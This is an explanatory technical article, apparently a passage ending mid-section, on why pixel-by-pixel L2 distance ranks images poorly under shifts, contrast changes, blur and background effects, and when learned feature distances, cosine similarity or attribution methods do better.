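# Why pixel-by-pixel L2 distance selects similar images badly, and when distance between learned features does better

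## What does pixel distance compute, and what could "similar" mean?

Image similarity search finds the images in a collection that are most like a given one. People use it to sort photo archives, to explain a classifier's decision by showing training images that resemble the input, and to search an image generator's training set for an original it may have copied. All of these uses require a number for how far apart two images are.

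The simplest such number is the Euclidean length of the difference between the two images, subtracted pixel by pixel. It takes little compute and has no settings to tune, but it has a poor reputation. In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture for a Stanford course on computer vision, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) say that nobody classifies images by pixel distance to the nearest examples, because such distances are "not informative".

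### The arithmetic of pixel distance

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a greyscale image holds one whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels therefore has 1,440,000 numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072.

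Write those numbers out in a fixed order, say row by row, and the grid becomes one long list, or vector. A vector with N entries is a point in a space with N dimensions, so two images of equal size are two points in the same space. The pixel L2 distance is the length of the straight line between them:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_N − y_N)²]

Here x₁ is the first number in one image, y₁ is the number at the same position in the other, and so on. Engineers more often quote the mean squared error (MSE), which is the same sum divided by N, without the square root. Since d² = N × MSE, the two measures always rank images of the same size in the same order, so criticisms of one also apply to the other. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, wrote that MSE had dominated signal processing for more than fifty years.

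Li and colleagues use a four-pixel image in their lecture, with 56 and 231 in the top row and 24 and 2 in the bottom row. As a vector it is (56, 231, 24, 2). Take a second image, (60, 228, 24, 14), and work through the formula:

- The differences are −4, 3, 0 and −12.
- Their squares are 16, 9, 0 and 144, which add up to 169.
- The L2 distance is √169 = 13, and the MSE is 169 / 4 = 42.25.

The last pixel supplies 144 of the 169 because squaring gives more weight to large differences. Squaring also removes the sign, so a pixel that gets darker counts the same as one that gets lighter by the same amount. A third image, (56, 231, 24, 15), differs from the original only in one corner, which is 13 levels higher, and it is also at distance 13. The formula measures the total amount of change, and very different changes can add up to the same total. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three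 altered copies, one with parts covered up, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are at the same pixel distance from the original.

### Shuffling the pixels

We can rearrange both four-pixel images by the same rule, moving the last pixel to the front, the first to second place and the second to the end. The images become (2, 56, 24, 231) and (14, 60, 24, 228). The differences are −12, −4, 0 and 3, the same four numbers as before in another order, so the distance is still 13.

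This works for images of any size and for any rearrangement, because the formula is a sum and the order of adding does not affect a sum. In matrix terms, a shuffle multiplies the image vector by a matrix Q that has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix (mathematicians call such matrices orthogonal), and so

‖Qx − Qy‖² = (x − y)ᵀ QᵀQ (x − y) = ‖x − y‖²

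Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. If we shuffle the pixels of the query and of every image in a collection in the same way, all the distances between them stay the same, and so does any ranking based on those distances.

This is useful for privacy. *Protection of SVM Model with Secret Key from Unauthorized Access* (2021) applies it to support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that in their common forms use only distances or inner products between images. (An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.) Shuffling preserves both quantities, so an SVM performs as well on shuffled images as on the originals, even though a person would struggle to say what the shuffled images show. The equal performance means that the arrangement of the pixels contributed nothing to the SVM's accuracy.

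The arrangement of pixels strongly affects how people see an image, as Wang and Bovik demonstrate. They add random noise to a photograph, then sort the pixels of the clean photograph by brightness and apply the same reordering to the noisy one. Sorting doesn't change the MSE between the clean and noisy images, but it makes the noise look much worse. This is probably because sorting turns the picture into a smooth ramp from dark to light. In another of their examples, noise that is nearly invisible in textured parts of a picture looks severe in smooth parts.

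The pixel formula contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. It compares position 1,000 in one image with position 1,000 in the other, regardless of where the other positions lie in the picture. Most of the failures of pixel distance trace back to this. For example, if a vertical white line one pixel wide on a black background moves one column to the right, the new image is exactly as far from the original as if the line had moved to the far edge. *Learning IMED via Shift-Invariant Transformation* studies a distance that takes the spatial relationship between pixels into account. The method applies a linear transformation to both images, then uses the ordinary Euclidean formula.

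### Nearest neighbours, feature vectors and cosine similarity

For a given distance, the nearest neighbour of a query image is the image in the collection at the smallest distance from it, and the k nearest neighbours are the k closest images. The obvious way to find them is to measure the distance from the query to every image in the collection. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this takes about 154 million squared differences per query, which is little work for a modern computer. The simplest classifier that Li and colleagues teach stores all the training images, searches them this way, and gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour.

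Every query has a nearest neighbour, even in a collection that holds nothing like it, and a distance of 13 means little unless the reader knows what distances are usual. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, points out that this makes it hard to offer the nearest case as a justification, because it is unclear how close the case must be. He adds that default measures such as Euclidean distance typically give no meaningful notion of similarity, since some of the numbers that describe a case matter more than others and their importance can depend on one another.

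One remedy is to apply the same formula to different numbers. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list. The list at a chosen layer is the image's feature vector, or embedding. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) writes both pixel distance and feature distance as ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖², where φ is whatever turns an image into a vector. The result is squared pixel distance if φ leaves the image unchanged, and a squared feature distance if φ is the network up to its last hidden layer, the one just before the output.

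The shuffling argument also applies to feature vectors, since reordering the entries of both vectors in the same way doesn't change the distance between them. But this does no harm when each entry describes a property of the whole picture rather than a place in it. Whether the entries describe useful properties depends on how the network learned them.

Feature vectors often come with a different comparison, cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

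cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so it can give a different nearest neighbour from L2 distance. Take the query (3, 4) and the candidates (6, 8) and (4, 3). By L2 distance, (4, 3) is closer, at about 1.41 from the query, while (6, 8) is 5 away. By cosine similarity, (6, 8) is closer because it is the query at double the length, so its similarity is exactly 1, compared with 0.96 for (4, 3).

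The disagreement disappears once every vector has length 1. Expanding the square gives ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2⟨a, b⟩, and for unit vectors the first two terms are 1 and the inner product is the cosine, so

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

Scaled to unit length, the query becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the candidate (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6). Their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96, where 0.96 is their cosine similarity. L2 distance and cosine similarity therefore always pick the same neighbours on unit vectors. Choosing between them means deciding whether length should count.

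### Similar in what respect, and to whom?

This leaves open what the distance should measure. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means almost nothing unless we say in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, illustrate his point with the remark that John is similar to Bill, which a listener can't interpret until the speaker explains that both are keen chess players. They only partly agree with Goodman, because they think the process of comparing two things determines the relevant respects in fairly regular ways, so similarity is still a usable idea. But they also report that people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the experimenter mentioned pets than when there was no context.

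Images, too, can be similar in different respects. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture of a cow statue beside four candidates that resemble it in different ways, such as the cow's colour, its pose or the ground it stands on. A viewer has no obvious answer when asked which candidate is most similar overall, but does when asked about pose. Pixel L2 and the more refined measures that researchers designed or trained to match human vision give a single number for each pair, so they can't take the question into account. Some recent retrieval methods can. For example, *CLAY* (2026) lets a user state the condition that matters and adjusts the comparison to fit, without recomputing the features of the stored images.

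Choosing a respect still leaves open what the selection is for, and here three aims are easy to run together.

**"Similar" can mean that two images look alike to a person**, as two photographs of the same statue taken a step apart do. Only people can judge this, so researchers show them three images at a time and ask which is the odd one out, or which of two is more similar to the third.

**Images that a given model treats alike** can look nothing like each other. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity at a chosen layer of a network as a natural photograph did. The network gave both images the same label. When the images were matched at the network's last layers, people who had to sort the synthetic ones into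 sixteen categories did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise to them.

**Training images that caused an output.** In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) define the influential images for a generated picture as those without which the model can no longer produce it. To test a ranked list of candidates, they remove the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images from a training set of about 100,000, retrain the generator from scratch and measure how badly it now does on that picture. This definition doesn't depend on resemblance. If a training set held a hundred near-copies of one photograph, each almost identical to the output, removing any one of them would probably change very little.

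A measure can do well on one of these and badly on another. Hanawa and colleagues compared ways of choosing the training image that best supports a classifier's decision. One was the influence function, which estimates how much a training example affected the model. Its rankings changed when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, as they should if they depend on the model. But its top-ranked image was in the predicted class only about 37% of the time on average, compared with 88% for L2 distance at the last hidden layer. The influence function may be a reasonable way to find which training images caused a prediction, but it is an odd way to find a similar picture.

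The reverse mistake, treating similar images as influential, is more common because similarity takes much less computation to measure than cause. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues found that searching with ready-made features from DINO, a widely used image network, was fast but poor at finding influential images. One reason, given by Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, is that a distance between features ignores how the generator behaves. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which concerns text, retrieves the training passages that the model represents as most like its output, under the heading "Similarity not causation", and does not claim that those passages influenced the output.

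Measures of visual similarity can disagree with one another. In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) ranked pairs of object classes by five such measures, ranging from MSE to the mistakes that trained classifiers make. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.17, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They averaged over whole classes of tiny images, so little can be inferred from this figure about any particular pair of photographs. But it suggests that results for one measure need to be checked before they are applied to another.

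Different uses of similarity search depend on these aims to different degrees. Retrieval, where someone searches a collection for pictures like one they already have, depends mostly on what people see, in whatever respect they care about. Explanation by example is more demanding. It typically claims that a model calls a picture a cat because similar pictures in its training set were cats, which is only true if the pictures are similar for the model. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that a person can still misread a faithful example. A viewer shown two things that are both red and round may credit the colour when the model relied on the shape.

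People checking whether a generated image copies a training image compare how the two look, but they often want to show that one caused the other, for instance in a copyright dispute. A near-identical training image is strong evidence of copying. Failing to find one by pixel distance is much weaker evidence against copying, because the search can miss an original that is shifted by a few pixels.

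## Why does a shifted copy of a pattern count as a different image?

The L2 distance between an image and a slightly shifted copy depends on how similar the image's pixels are to other pixels separated from them by the length of the shift.

### The cost of a shift

Let x be a greyscale image with N pixels, mean brightness μ and variance σ², the average squared difference between a pixel and the mean. Let y be a copy of x shifted d columns to the right, so that yᵢ is the pixel d columns to the left of position i in x. Columns that fall off the right edge wrap around to the left. The copy therefore has the same N pixel values in different positions, with exactly the same mean and variance.

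Subtracting μ from both images leaves their differences unchanged, so we can expand the square like this:

Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² + Σ(yᵢ − μ)² − 2Σ(xᵢ − μ)(yᵢ − μ)

The first two sums are Nσ² each, by the definition of variance. The last sum, without its factor of −2, is Nσ²ρ(d), where ρ(d) is the correlation between pixels d columns apart. It is 1 if such pixels are always equal, 0 if the brightness of one gives no (linear) hint about the other, and −1 if they always lie equally far from the mean on opposite sides. So

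‖x − y‖² = 2Nσ²(1 − ρ(d))

An unrelated image with the same mean and variance has a correlation of about 0 with x, so its squared distance from x is about 2Nσ². The factor 1 − ρ(d) is therefore the squared distance of the shifted copy as a fraction of the squared distance of an unrelated image. If pixels d columns apart have a correlation of 0.9, the copy's squared distance is 10% of the unrelated image's. If the correlation is 0, the two are equally far from x, and if it is negative, the copy is farther.

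A flat image in which every pixel equals μ has a squared distance of Nσ² from the original, because only the first sum is nonzero. When ρ(d) is below one half, the flat image is therefore closer to the original than the shifted copy is. With a real camera, new content enters at one edge instead of wrapping around, so the formula is approximate, but the error is small if the shift is small compared with the image width.

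### Stripes and a thin line

A simple test uses vertical stripes that repeat every 8 columns, four white and then four black. White pixels have the value +1 and black pixels −1, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 1.

Shifting the stripes by one column changes two columns in every block of 8, one at each edge between black and white. Each changed pixel differs from the original by 2, so the average squared difference is 2 × 2² / 8 = 1 per pixel, and the squared distance is N. Each further column of shift changes two more columns per block, up to a shift of 4. The table gives L2 distances for these copies and for two plainly different images, all at 64 by 64 pixels.

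| Image compared with the original stripes | Squared distance | L2 distance at 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Same stripes, shifted by 1 | N | 64 |
| Blank mid-grey image | N | 64 |
| Same stripes, shifted by 2 | 2N | 90.5 |
| Stripes half as wide (period 4) | 2N | 90.5 |
| Same stripes, shifted by 3 | 3N | 110.9 |
| Same stripes, shifted by 4 | 4N | 128 |

The narrower stripes are at a squared distance of 2N from the wide stripes however we line them up, because any four neighbouring columns of them contain two white and two black, and so match a wide stripe at exactly half its pixels. Random black and white dots would also be at about 2N. The wide stripes shifted by half a period are at 4N, twice the squared distance of either.

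Shifting the stripes by four columns turns every white pixel black and every black pixel white. Pixel values lie between −1 and +1, so two images can't differ by more than 2 at any pixel, and this copy differs from the original by 2 at every pixel. No image is farther from the original in pixel distance, although most people would describe the two pictures in the same words. A feature that measures how much striping of this width a picture contains, wherever the stripes lie, would have the same value for both. Shifting the stripes another four columns brings the distance back to zero, so the distance doesn't grow steadily with the size of the shift.

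The thin vertical line is white (1) on a black background (0), one pixel wide and H pixels tall. Whether it moves one column or ten, H pixels go dark and H others light up, so the squared distance from the original is 2H. An entirely black image differs from the original only in the H pixels where the line was, so its squared distance is H, which makes it closer than either shifted copy.

Even a horizontal line is slightly closer to the vertical line than the shifted copies are. In a square image, the two lines share the one pixel where they cross, so the squared distance between them is 2H − 2. At H = 64 that is 126, compared with 128 for the vertical line shifted by one pixel.

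The same thing happens to anything that moves by more than its own width on a plain background. Each column that a bar w pixels wide moves adds 2H to the squared distance until the bar has cleared its old position. After that, the squared distance stays at 2wH no matter how much farther the bar moves.

### Photographs, fine detail and resolution

Photographs rarely behave this badly, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. We can see how much this helps by taking a pattern whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, as a sine wave, once every λ pixels. Its correlation is ρ(d) = cos(2πd/λ). After a shift of one pixel, the squared distance as a share of the figure for an unrelated image is

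- 0.5% for a wave 64 pixels long,
- 29% for a wave 8 pixels long,
- 100% for a wave 4 pixels long,
- 200% for a wave 2 pixels long, which the shift turns into its own negative.

Any picture is a mixture of such waves, and each contributes to the distance in proportion to its share of the variance. In natural scenes, long waves have by far the largest share. Borji (2018) notes in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, a review of ways to test image generators, that the average power of natural scenes falls roughly with the square of the frequency. So a small shift of a typical photograph produces only a small distance, which grows gradually with the shift. A picture of grass, fur, fabric or printed text has much more of its variance in short waves, so a shift of a few pixels can put it as far from the original as an unrelated picture.

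The same camera movement shifts a high-resolution image by more pixels than a low-resolution one. If the view drifts by half a percent of its width between two shots of the same scene, a thumbnail 200 pixels wide shifts by one pixel, while an original 4,000 pixels wide shifts by 20. In the original, L2 distance then compares every hair or blade of grass a few pixels across with whatever was 20 pixels away. The thumbnail has averaged most of that detail out. Broad shapes add the same average error per pixel in both versions, so the original's average error is higher by the amount its extra fine detail adds.

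### Equal distances for unequal changes

The formula also lets us compare a shift with other kinds of change. For example, a greyscale photograph of 256 by 256 pixels might have a mean of 120, a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 50 and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring pixels, which are made-up but unremarkable values. Shifting it by one pixel gives a mean squared difference of 2 × 2,500 × 0.05 = 250 per pixel. Brightening the whole picture by about 16 levels gives about the same difference, since 16² is 256. So does pasting a black square of about 31 by 31 pixels over an average part of it, because the squared difference for a blacked-out pixel averages 120² + 50² = 16,900 and the square covers 1.5% of the picture.

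This is how the covered, shifted and tinted portraits in the Stanford lecture by Li and colleagues can all be equally far from the original, even though the covering permanently hides part of the picture and the shift is nearly invisible. The equal distances alone don't show that a search would return the wrong picture, because all three copies could still be closer to the original than anything else in the collection.

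A real search does show this for colour. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a training set built from Tiny Images, a large collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. To exclude anything that also appeared in a particular test set, the researchers retrieved the 100 closest candidates for each test image and checked them by eye. For one test image, a different picture was closer, at a distance of 7.69, than an almost identical one, at 7.76. Their explanation was that a change of colour can add more distance than a change of content, so no cut-off on the distance would have removed the copies and kept the rest.

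### Rotation, scale, viewpoint and pose

Most changes that leave a subject recognisable are also shifts, but by different amounts in different parts of the picture. The squared L2 distance is then roughly the sum of the shift formula's values for each patch.

Rotating a picture by a small angle θ (in radians) about its centre moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by about rθ. In an image 224 pixels wide, a one-degree turn moves the middle of each edge by about 2 pixels, and a five-degree turn moves it by nearly 10. Enlarging the picture by 2% also moves the edges by about 2 pixels. Pixels near the centre move less, so a face there may still roughly match the original after either change, but a detailed background will not.

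A change of viewpoint is harder to correct for, because no single shift or rotation of the image could undo it. When a camera moves sideways, near objects slide across the frame faster than distant ones, and surfaces that were hidden come into view. Li and colleagues note in the same lecture that all the pixels change when the camera moves.

A change of pose is harder still, since a cat that stands up moves its legs one way and its head another, and its outline changes. If the cat is black and the floor is pale, each pixel that changes from cat to floor differs by nearly the maximum amount. An image of a different black animal lying where the cat lay may have a much smaller L2 distance from the original.

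### What shifts do to a search

A shifted query returns the wrong image only if some other image in the collection is closer than the right one. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, tested this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They cropped the top-left 28 by 28 pixels of each 32-by-32 image and used these crops as the collection. They then made four sets of queries by moving the cropping window 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels both down and to the right. Each query shared most of its pixels with its true source in the collection.

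In their examples, a shift of two pixels hardly changes an image to the eye but is enough to give it a different nearest neighbour. Two pixels are about 7% of the width of such a crop, or some 70 pixels on a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, so the shift isn't invisible at every scale. But it is far smaller than the difference between two photographs of the same object. They add that a bigger collection makes a switch more likely. The true source stays at the same distance as the collection grows, while each added image is another chance for a closer match.

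Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, measured how often a shift changes which image is closest when there are two candidates instead of 50,000. They used a public set of 36,344 samples, each with a reference image and two distorted versions of it, and recorded which version was closer to the reference. They then shifted both versions sideways by the same few pixels, left the reference in place, and compared them again. At 64 by 64 pixels, the closer version by L2 distance changed in 12.3% of cases after a shift of one pixel, 23.1% after two and 28.8% after three. Choosing at random each time would give 50%. At 256 by 256 pixels the rates were 3.6%, 7.6% and 10.8%. We would expect lower rates at this size because each pixel covers less of the scene. A one-pixel shift at the smaller size is equivalent to a four-pixel shift at the larger one, and its rate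 of 12.3% is in line with the 10.8% for a three-pixel shift at the larger size.

They also showed thirty participants pairs of images side by side and asked whether the two were the same. The participants knew that one image might have been shifted. They called the pair the same in 93.3% of responses when there was no shift, 80.7% when the shift was one pixel, 56.0% when it was two, and 10% when it was nine. So people can see a shift of several pixels when they look for one. Pixel distance fails because it treats a visible but trivial shift as a large change in the picture.

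A more refined measure than squared pixel differences is still sensitive to shifts if it compares images position by position. *MS-SSIM*, for instance, compares local brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports that MS-SSIM's score for agreement with human choices fell by more than 7 percentage points after a shift of two pixels.

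### Nearest neighbours as evidence against copying

Researchers who build image generators have long used this kind of search to argue that their models have not memorised the training set. They print some generated images next to the nearest training images and point out that the two look different. This argument works only if the search would place a copied training image among the nearest neighbours.

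Theis and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiment to challenge this argument. A model that stores the training images and returns them slightly transformed easily passes the test, and they concluded that the method can detect only the most obvious overfitting. Such a model could arise in practice, because developers often add randomly cropped or mirrored copies of images to a training set, and a generator that memorised one of those copies would reproduce a shifted or mirrored version of the original. Borji repeated the objection in his review three years later.

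Theis and colleagues suggested choosing the neighbours with a measure closer to human perception and showing more than one, though these are only partial remedies. They also pointed out that a model may overfit without reproducing any training picture, for example by producing only a small fraction of all plausible images. A nearest-neighbour search cannot detect this with any distance, because there is no close match to find.

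In *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) still used Euclidean distance to check for overfitting. They trained a generator on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and showed the 10 nearest training images for each generated face. Because these were quite different from the generated face, they suggested that the model is not prone to overfitting. They first reduced each 64-by-64 image to 100 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which a set of images varies most. For photographs these are mostly broad, smooth patterns, so the comparison is probably more tolerant of a one-pixel shift than a comparison of raw pixels. It could still miss a copy that is mirrored or moved by a tenth of the frame.

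*Distance Marching for Generative Modeling* (2026) goes further, with larger images. It shows the three nearest training images by plain L2 distance for samples of 256 by 256 pixels, and states that the large distances and distinct content "confirm" that the model does not memorise. But if a sample were a shifted copy of a training image with enough fine detail, the L2 distance between them would also be large, and the search could miss the original and return other images. The check is good evidence that the samples shown are not exact, aligned copies, but it shows little beyond that.

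Other recent work no longer relies on pixels alone. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows the ten closest training images in pixel space beside the ten closest by a network's features. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) retrieves neighbours with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) searches with five measures, only one of which uses pixels. It found no near-duplicates under any of them, but it checked only five generated images, which is too few to rule out a model that copies occasionally.

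Pixel distance can also wrongly suggest that a model has memorised its training images. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) tests for memorisation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by comparing how far generated digits lie from the training images with how far they lie from test images the model never saw. It measures the difference as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where 0 means they are identical. This gap was 0.085 in pixel space, among the largest in the paper's results, but with a network's features it was close to the gap between two sets of real digits. According to the paper, different people wrote the test digits and pixel distance is sensitive to the slant and stroke of handwriting, so the two sets of distances can differ even if the model has copied nothing. The paper therefore reports the pixel figures as a sanity check and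 bases its conclusion on the features.

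## Why does the nearest image by pixels tend to be flat, blurred or alike only in background?

In the stripe example, a blank grey picture was as close to the stripes as a copy moved by one column, and closer than a copy moved by two. Whatever an image shows, blank and faded pictures are closer to it by pixel distance than most imperfect matches are.

### Why low contrast wins

Let x be the query with its mean brightness subtracted, so that each entry gives how far a pixel lies above or below the average. Let y be some other image, also with its mean subtracted, and scaled to the same length as x. Write ρ for the correlation between the two. The candidate a·y is then the second image with its contrast turned up or down: a = 1 is full contrast, a = 0.5 is faded to half, and a = 0 is a blank. Expanding the square and dividing by ‖x‖² gives

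‖x − a·y‖² / ‖x‖² = 1 + a² − 2aρ = (1 − ρ²) + (a − ρ)²

The result is smallest at a = ρ. With ρ = 0.2, a full-contrast image scores 1.6, the same image faded to a fifth of its contrast scores 0.96, and a blank image scores 1. Any full-contrast image, including a shifted copy, needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the blank. Most images in a collection have a correlation near 0 with any given query. They score about 1 + a², so L2 distance ranks them by contrast alone, lowest first.

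For example, suppose the query photograph has a mean pixel value of 120 and a standard deviation of 50. A second shot of the same scene from slightly to one side, with the same mean and standard deviation and a correlation of 0.4 with the query, has a mean squared difference from it of 2 × 2,500 × 0.6 = 3,000 per pixel. A photograph of a foggy field with a mean of 125, a standard deviation of 10 and no correlation with the query has a mean squared difference of only 2,500 + 100 + 25 = 2,625, so the search returns the foggy field instead of the second shot.

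*Video Inpainting of Complex Scenes* (2015) describes this problem in software that fills holes in a video by copying similar patches from elsewhere in it. The software kept choosing smooth patches where the hole needed texture. For patches of pure random noise, the squared distance between two patches is on average twice that between a noise patch and a flat patch with the same mean. A search needs only one good patch among many, so the researchers also simulated how often a random patch was a closer match than the flat one. This happened 8% of the time for patches of 3 by 3 pixels, 1% for 5 by 5, and about 5 times in a million for 9 by 9.

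Noise is the worst case for pixel-by-pixel matching. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are alike, so a patch has fewer independent values, and strong correlations arise by chance more often than in noise. Even so, recovering textures required adding a term to the distance for the average brightness difference between adjacent pixels around each point. This difference is high in any rough region, however its details are arranged.

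### Brightness, colour and background

The full squared distance also includes a term that subtracting the means removed, N(μₓ − μᵧ)², where N is the number of pixels and μₓ and μᵧ are the two images' mean brightnesses. If someone photographs the scene above again at dusk and every pixel comes out 60 levels darker, the mean squared difference from the original is 3,600, while a blank picture with the original's mean brightness is nearer, at 2,500. In colour images the term applies to red, green and blue separately, so an overall tint also adds to the distance.

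Large uniform areas dominate for a similar reason, which is that they contain most of the pixels. Imagine a greyscale picture of a dark bird (brightness 50) that covers a tenth of the frame, against a sky of brightness 180. Compare it with two candidates:

- An aeroplane of brightness 200 in the same position, on a sky of 185, has a mean squared difference of 0.1 × 150² + 0.9 × 5² ≈ 2,273.
- The identical bird in the identical position, in front of foliage of brightness 100, has 0.9 × 80² = 5,760.

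The aeroplane is much closer, even though the second picture matches the bird perfectly. With a subject this size, shifting the background by 85 levels adds as much distance as changing the subject from pure black to pure white.

Technica Curiosa's *Image Classification, Section 1* shows the effect on CIFAR-10. The nearest training image to a horse's head is a red car, presumably because both have a strong black background. The search returns an image of the right class in only about three of the ten examples shown. Ten examples are too few to estimate accuracy, but the errors are the kind we would expect from comparing pixels. Matching backgrounds still gives better than random results, because birds and aeroplanes, for example, appear against the sky more often than horses do.

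### Why blur costs so little

As with shifts, we can treat a picture as a mixture of long and short waves. Blurring removes the short waves and leaves the long ones nearly intact, so the squared distance between a photograph and its blurred copy is roughly the variance of the detail removed. If fine detail holds 5% of a photograph's variance, removing it gives a squared distance of 5% of ‖x‖². An unrelated image of equal contrast gives 200%, forty times as much. Yet the blur may have erased the eyelashes, the lettering and the weave of the cloth. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, call blur a well-known example of a change that is large to the eye and small in L2.

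Detail in the wrong place adds more to the L2 distance than missing detail does. Shifting a wave four pixels long by one pixel adds twice the wave's variance to the squared distance, while blurring the wave away adds its variance only once. The contrast rule also applies to a single band of waves, so where the candidate's detail doesn't line up with the query's, the contrast that minimizes the distance is zero.

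Wang and Bovik showed this with a photograph of Einstein. They made six altered copies: one with stretched contrast, one brightened, two with different kinds of noise, one compressed as a JPEG and one blurred. The copies obviously differ in quality, but their MSEs were all between 306 and 313. Shifting the photograph slightly to the left and right hardly affects its perceived quality, but gave MSEs of 873 and 871. By pixel distance, the blurred portrait is therefore much closer to the original than the sharp, slightly shifted one.

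A single photograph with hand-picked distortions can't show how common such cases are, but the researchers also describe an automatic version. All images with a given MSE from the original form a sphere around it in pixel space. An algorithm starts at a noisy copy on this sphere and moves along the surface, either raising or lowering SSIM, a score that compares local structure. The two resulting images have exactly the same MSE but very different visual quality, because quality depends on the direction of the change from the original, which MSE doesn't measure.

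### Models that minimise squared error

The same arithmetic makes a model blur its output if it learns by minimising squared error. Suppose several answers Y are possible for one input, and let m be their average. For any guess g, the expected error is

E‖Y − g‖² = E‖Y − m‖² + ‖m − g‖²

The expected squared error of a guess is the variance of the possible values, which doesn't depend on the guess, plus the squared distance from the guess to their average. The best guess is therefore the average, even if it is never a correct answer. For a pixel that is black (0) half the time and white (255) the other half, guessing mid-grey gives a squared error of about 16,256 every time. Guessing black gives an error of 0 half the time and 65,025 the other half, or about 32,513 on average. If an edge could lie in any of several columns, the average of the possible pictures is a smooth ramp across them,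 which looks like blur.

The video-filling software had the same problem. It computed each missing pixel as an average over the patches it had matched, and *Video Inpainting of Complex Scenes* reports that finely detailed regions often came out blurry even when all the matches were correct. The blurry filling could then be matched to smooth patches in the next round, so in the last step the researchers copied each pixel from the single best patch.

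### Does "nearest" mean anything with thousands of pixels?

A list of thousands of numbers raises a further worry, that all the images in a collection might be at nearly the same distance from the query. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved when this happens. They consider a fixed number of data points and a query chosen independently of them, and let the number of dimensions grow. Divide the squared distance from the query to a random data point by its average value. If the variance of this ratio shrinks to zero, then for any margin, however small, the probability that the farthest point is within that margin of the nearest one tends to 1. (The theorem also allows powers other than the square.)

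Independent dimensions meet the condition because the squared distance is then a sum of N independent terms, so its mean grows with N while its standard deviation grows only with √N. For normally distributed noise, the standard deviation is √(2/N) of the mean, or 2.6% for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. In a simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. In such a collection, a slight error in the data or in the choice of distance can change which point is nearest.

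The condition concerns how much the distances vary, and the number of dimensions matters only through its effect on that variation. Beyer and colleagues also scattered points on a flat plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, and the distances behaved as they do in two dimensions. Correlation alone doesn't prevent distances from bunching together. In another simulation, each coordinate was half the previous one plus a fresh random number, so every pair of coordinates was correlated, but the distances bunched together almost as badly as with independent coordinates.

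Photographs have strongly correlated pixels of the helpful sort, because a few broad patterns hold most of the variance. For normally distributed data whose independent patterns have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/D) of its mean, where

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

D acts as an effective number of dimensions and equals N if all the variances are equal. If a single pattern, such as overall brightness, holds half of the total variance, D is below 4 at any resolution, and the standard deviation is more than 70% of the mean. Distances between photographs therefore vary a good deal, but mainly because of brightness and large light and dark areas. The correlation between pixels that makes the distances vary also lets backgrounds decide the ranking.

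Beyer and colleagues searched about 13,500 real images using colour histograms, which count how much of each colour a picture contains, compressed to 64 numbers. For 15% of queries, at least half the collection was within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour. They advise checking the spread of distances before trusting a search, but note that a search stays meaningful in any number of dimensions if the collection contains an exact or nearly exact match.

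### Hubs

An effect related to distance concentration influences which images a search returns. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, but in high dimensions a few points, which they call hubs, appear in very many neighbour lists, while others appear in few or none.

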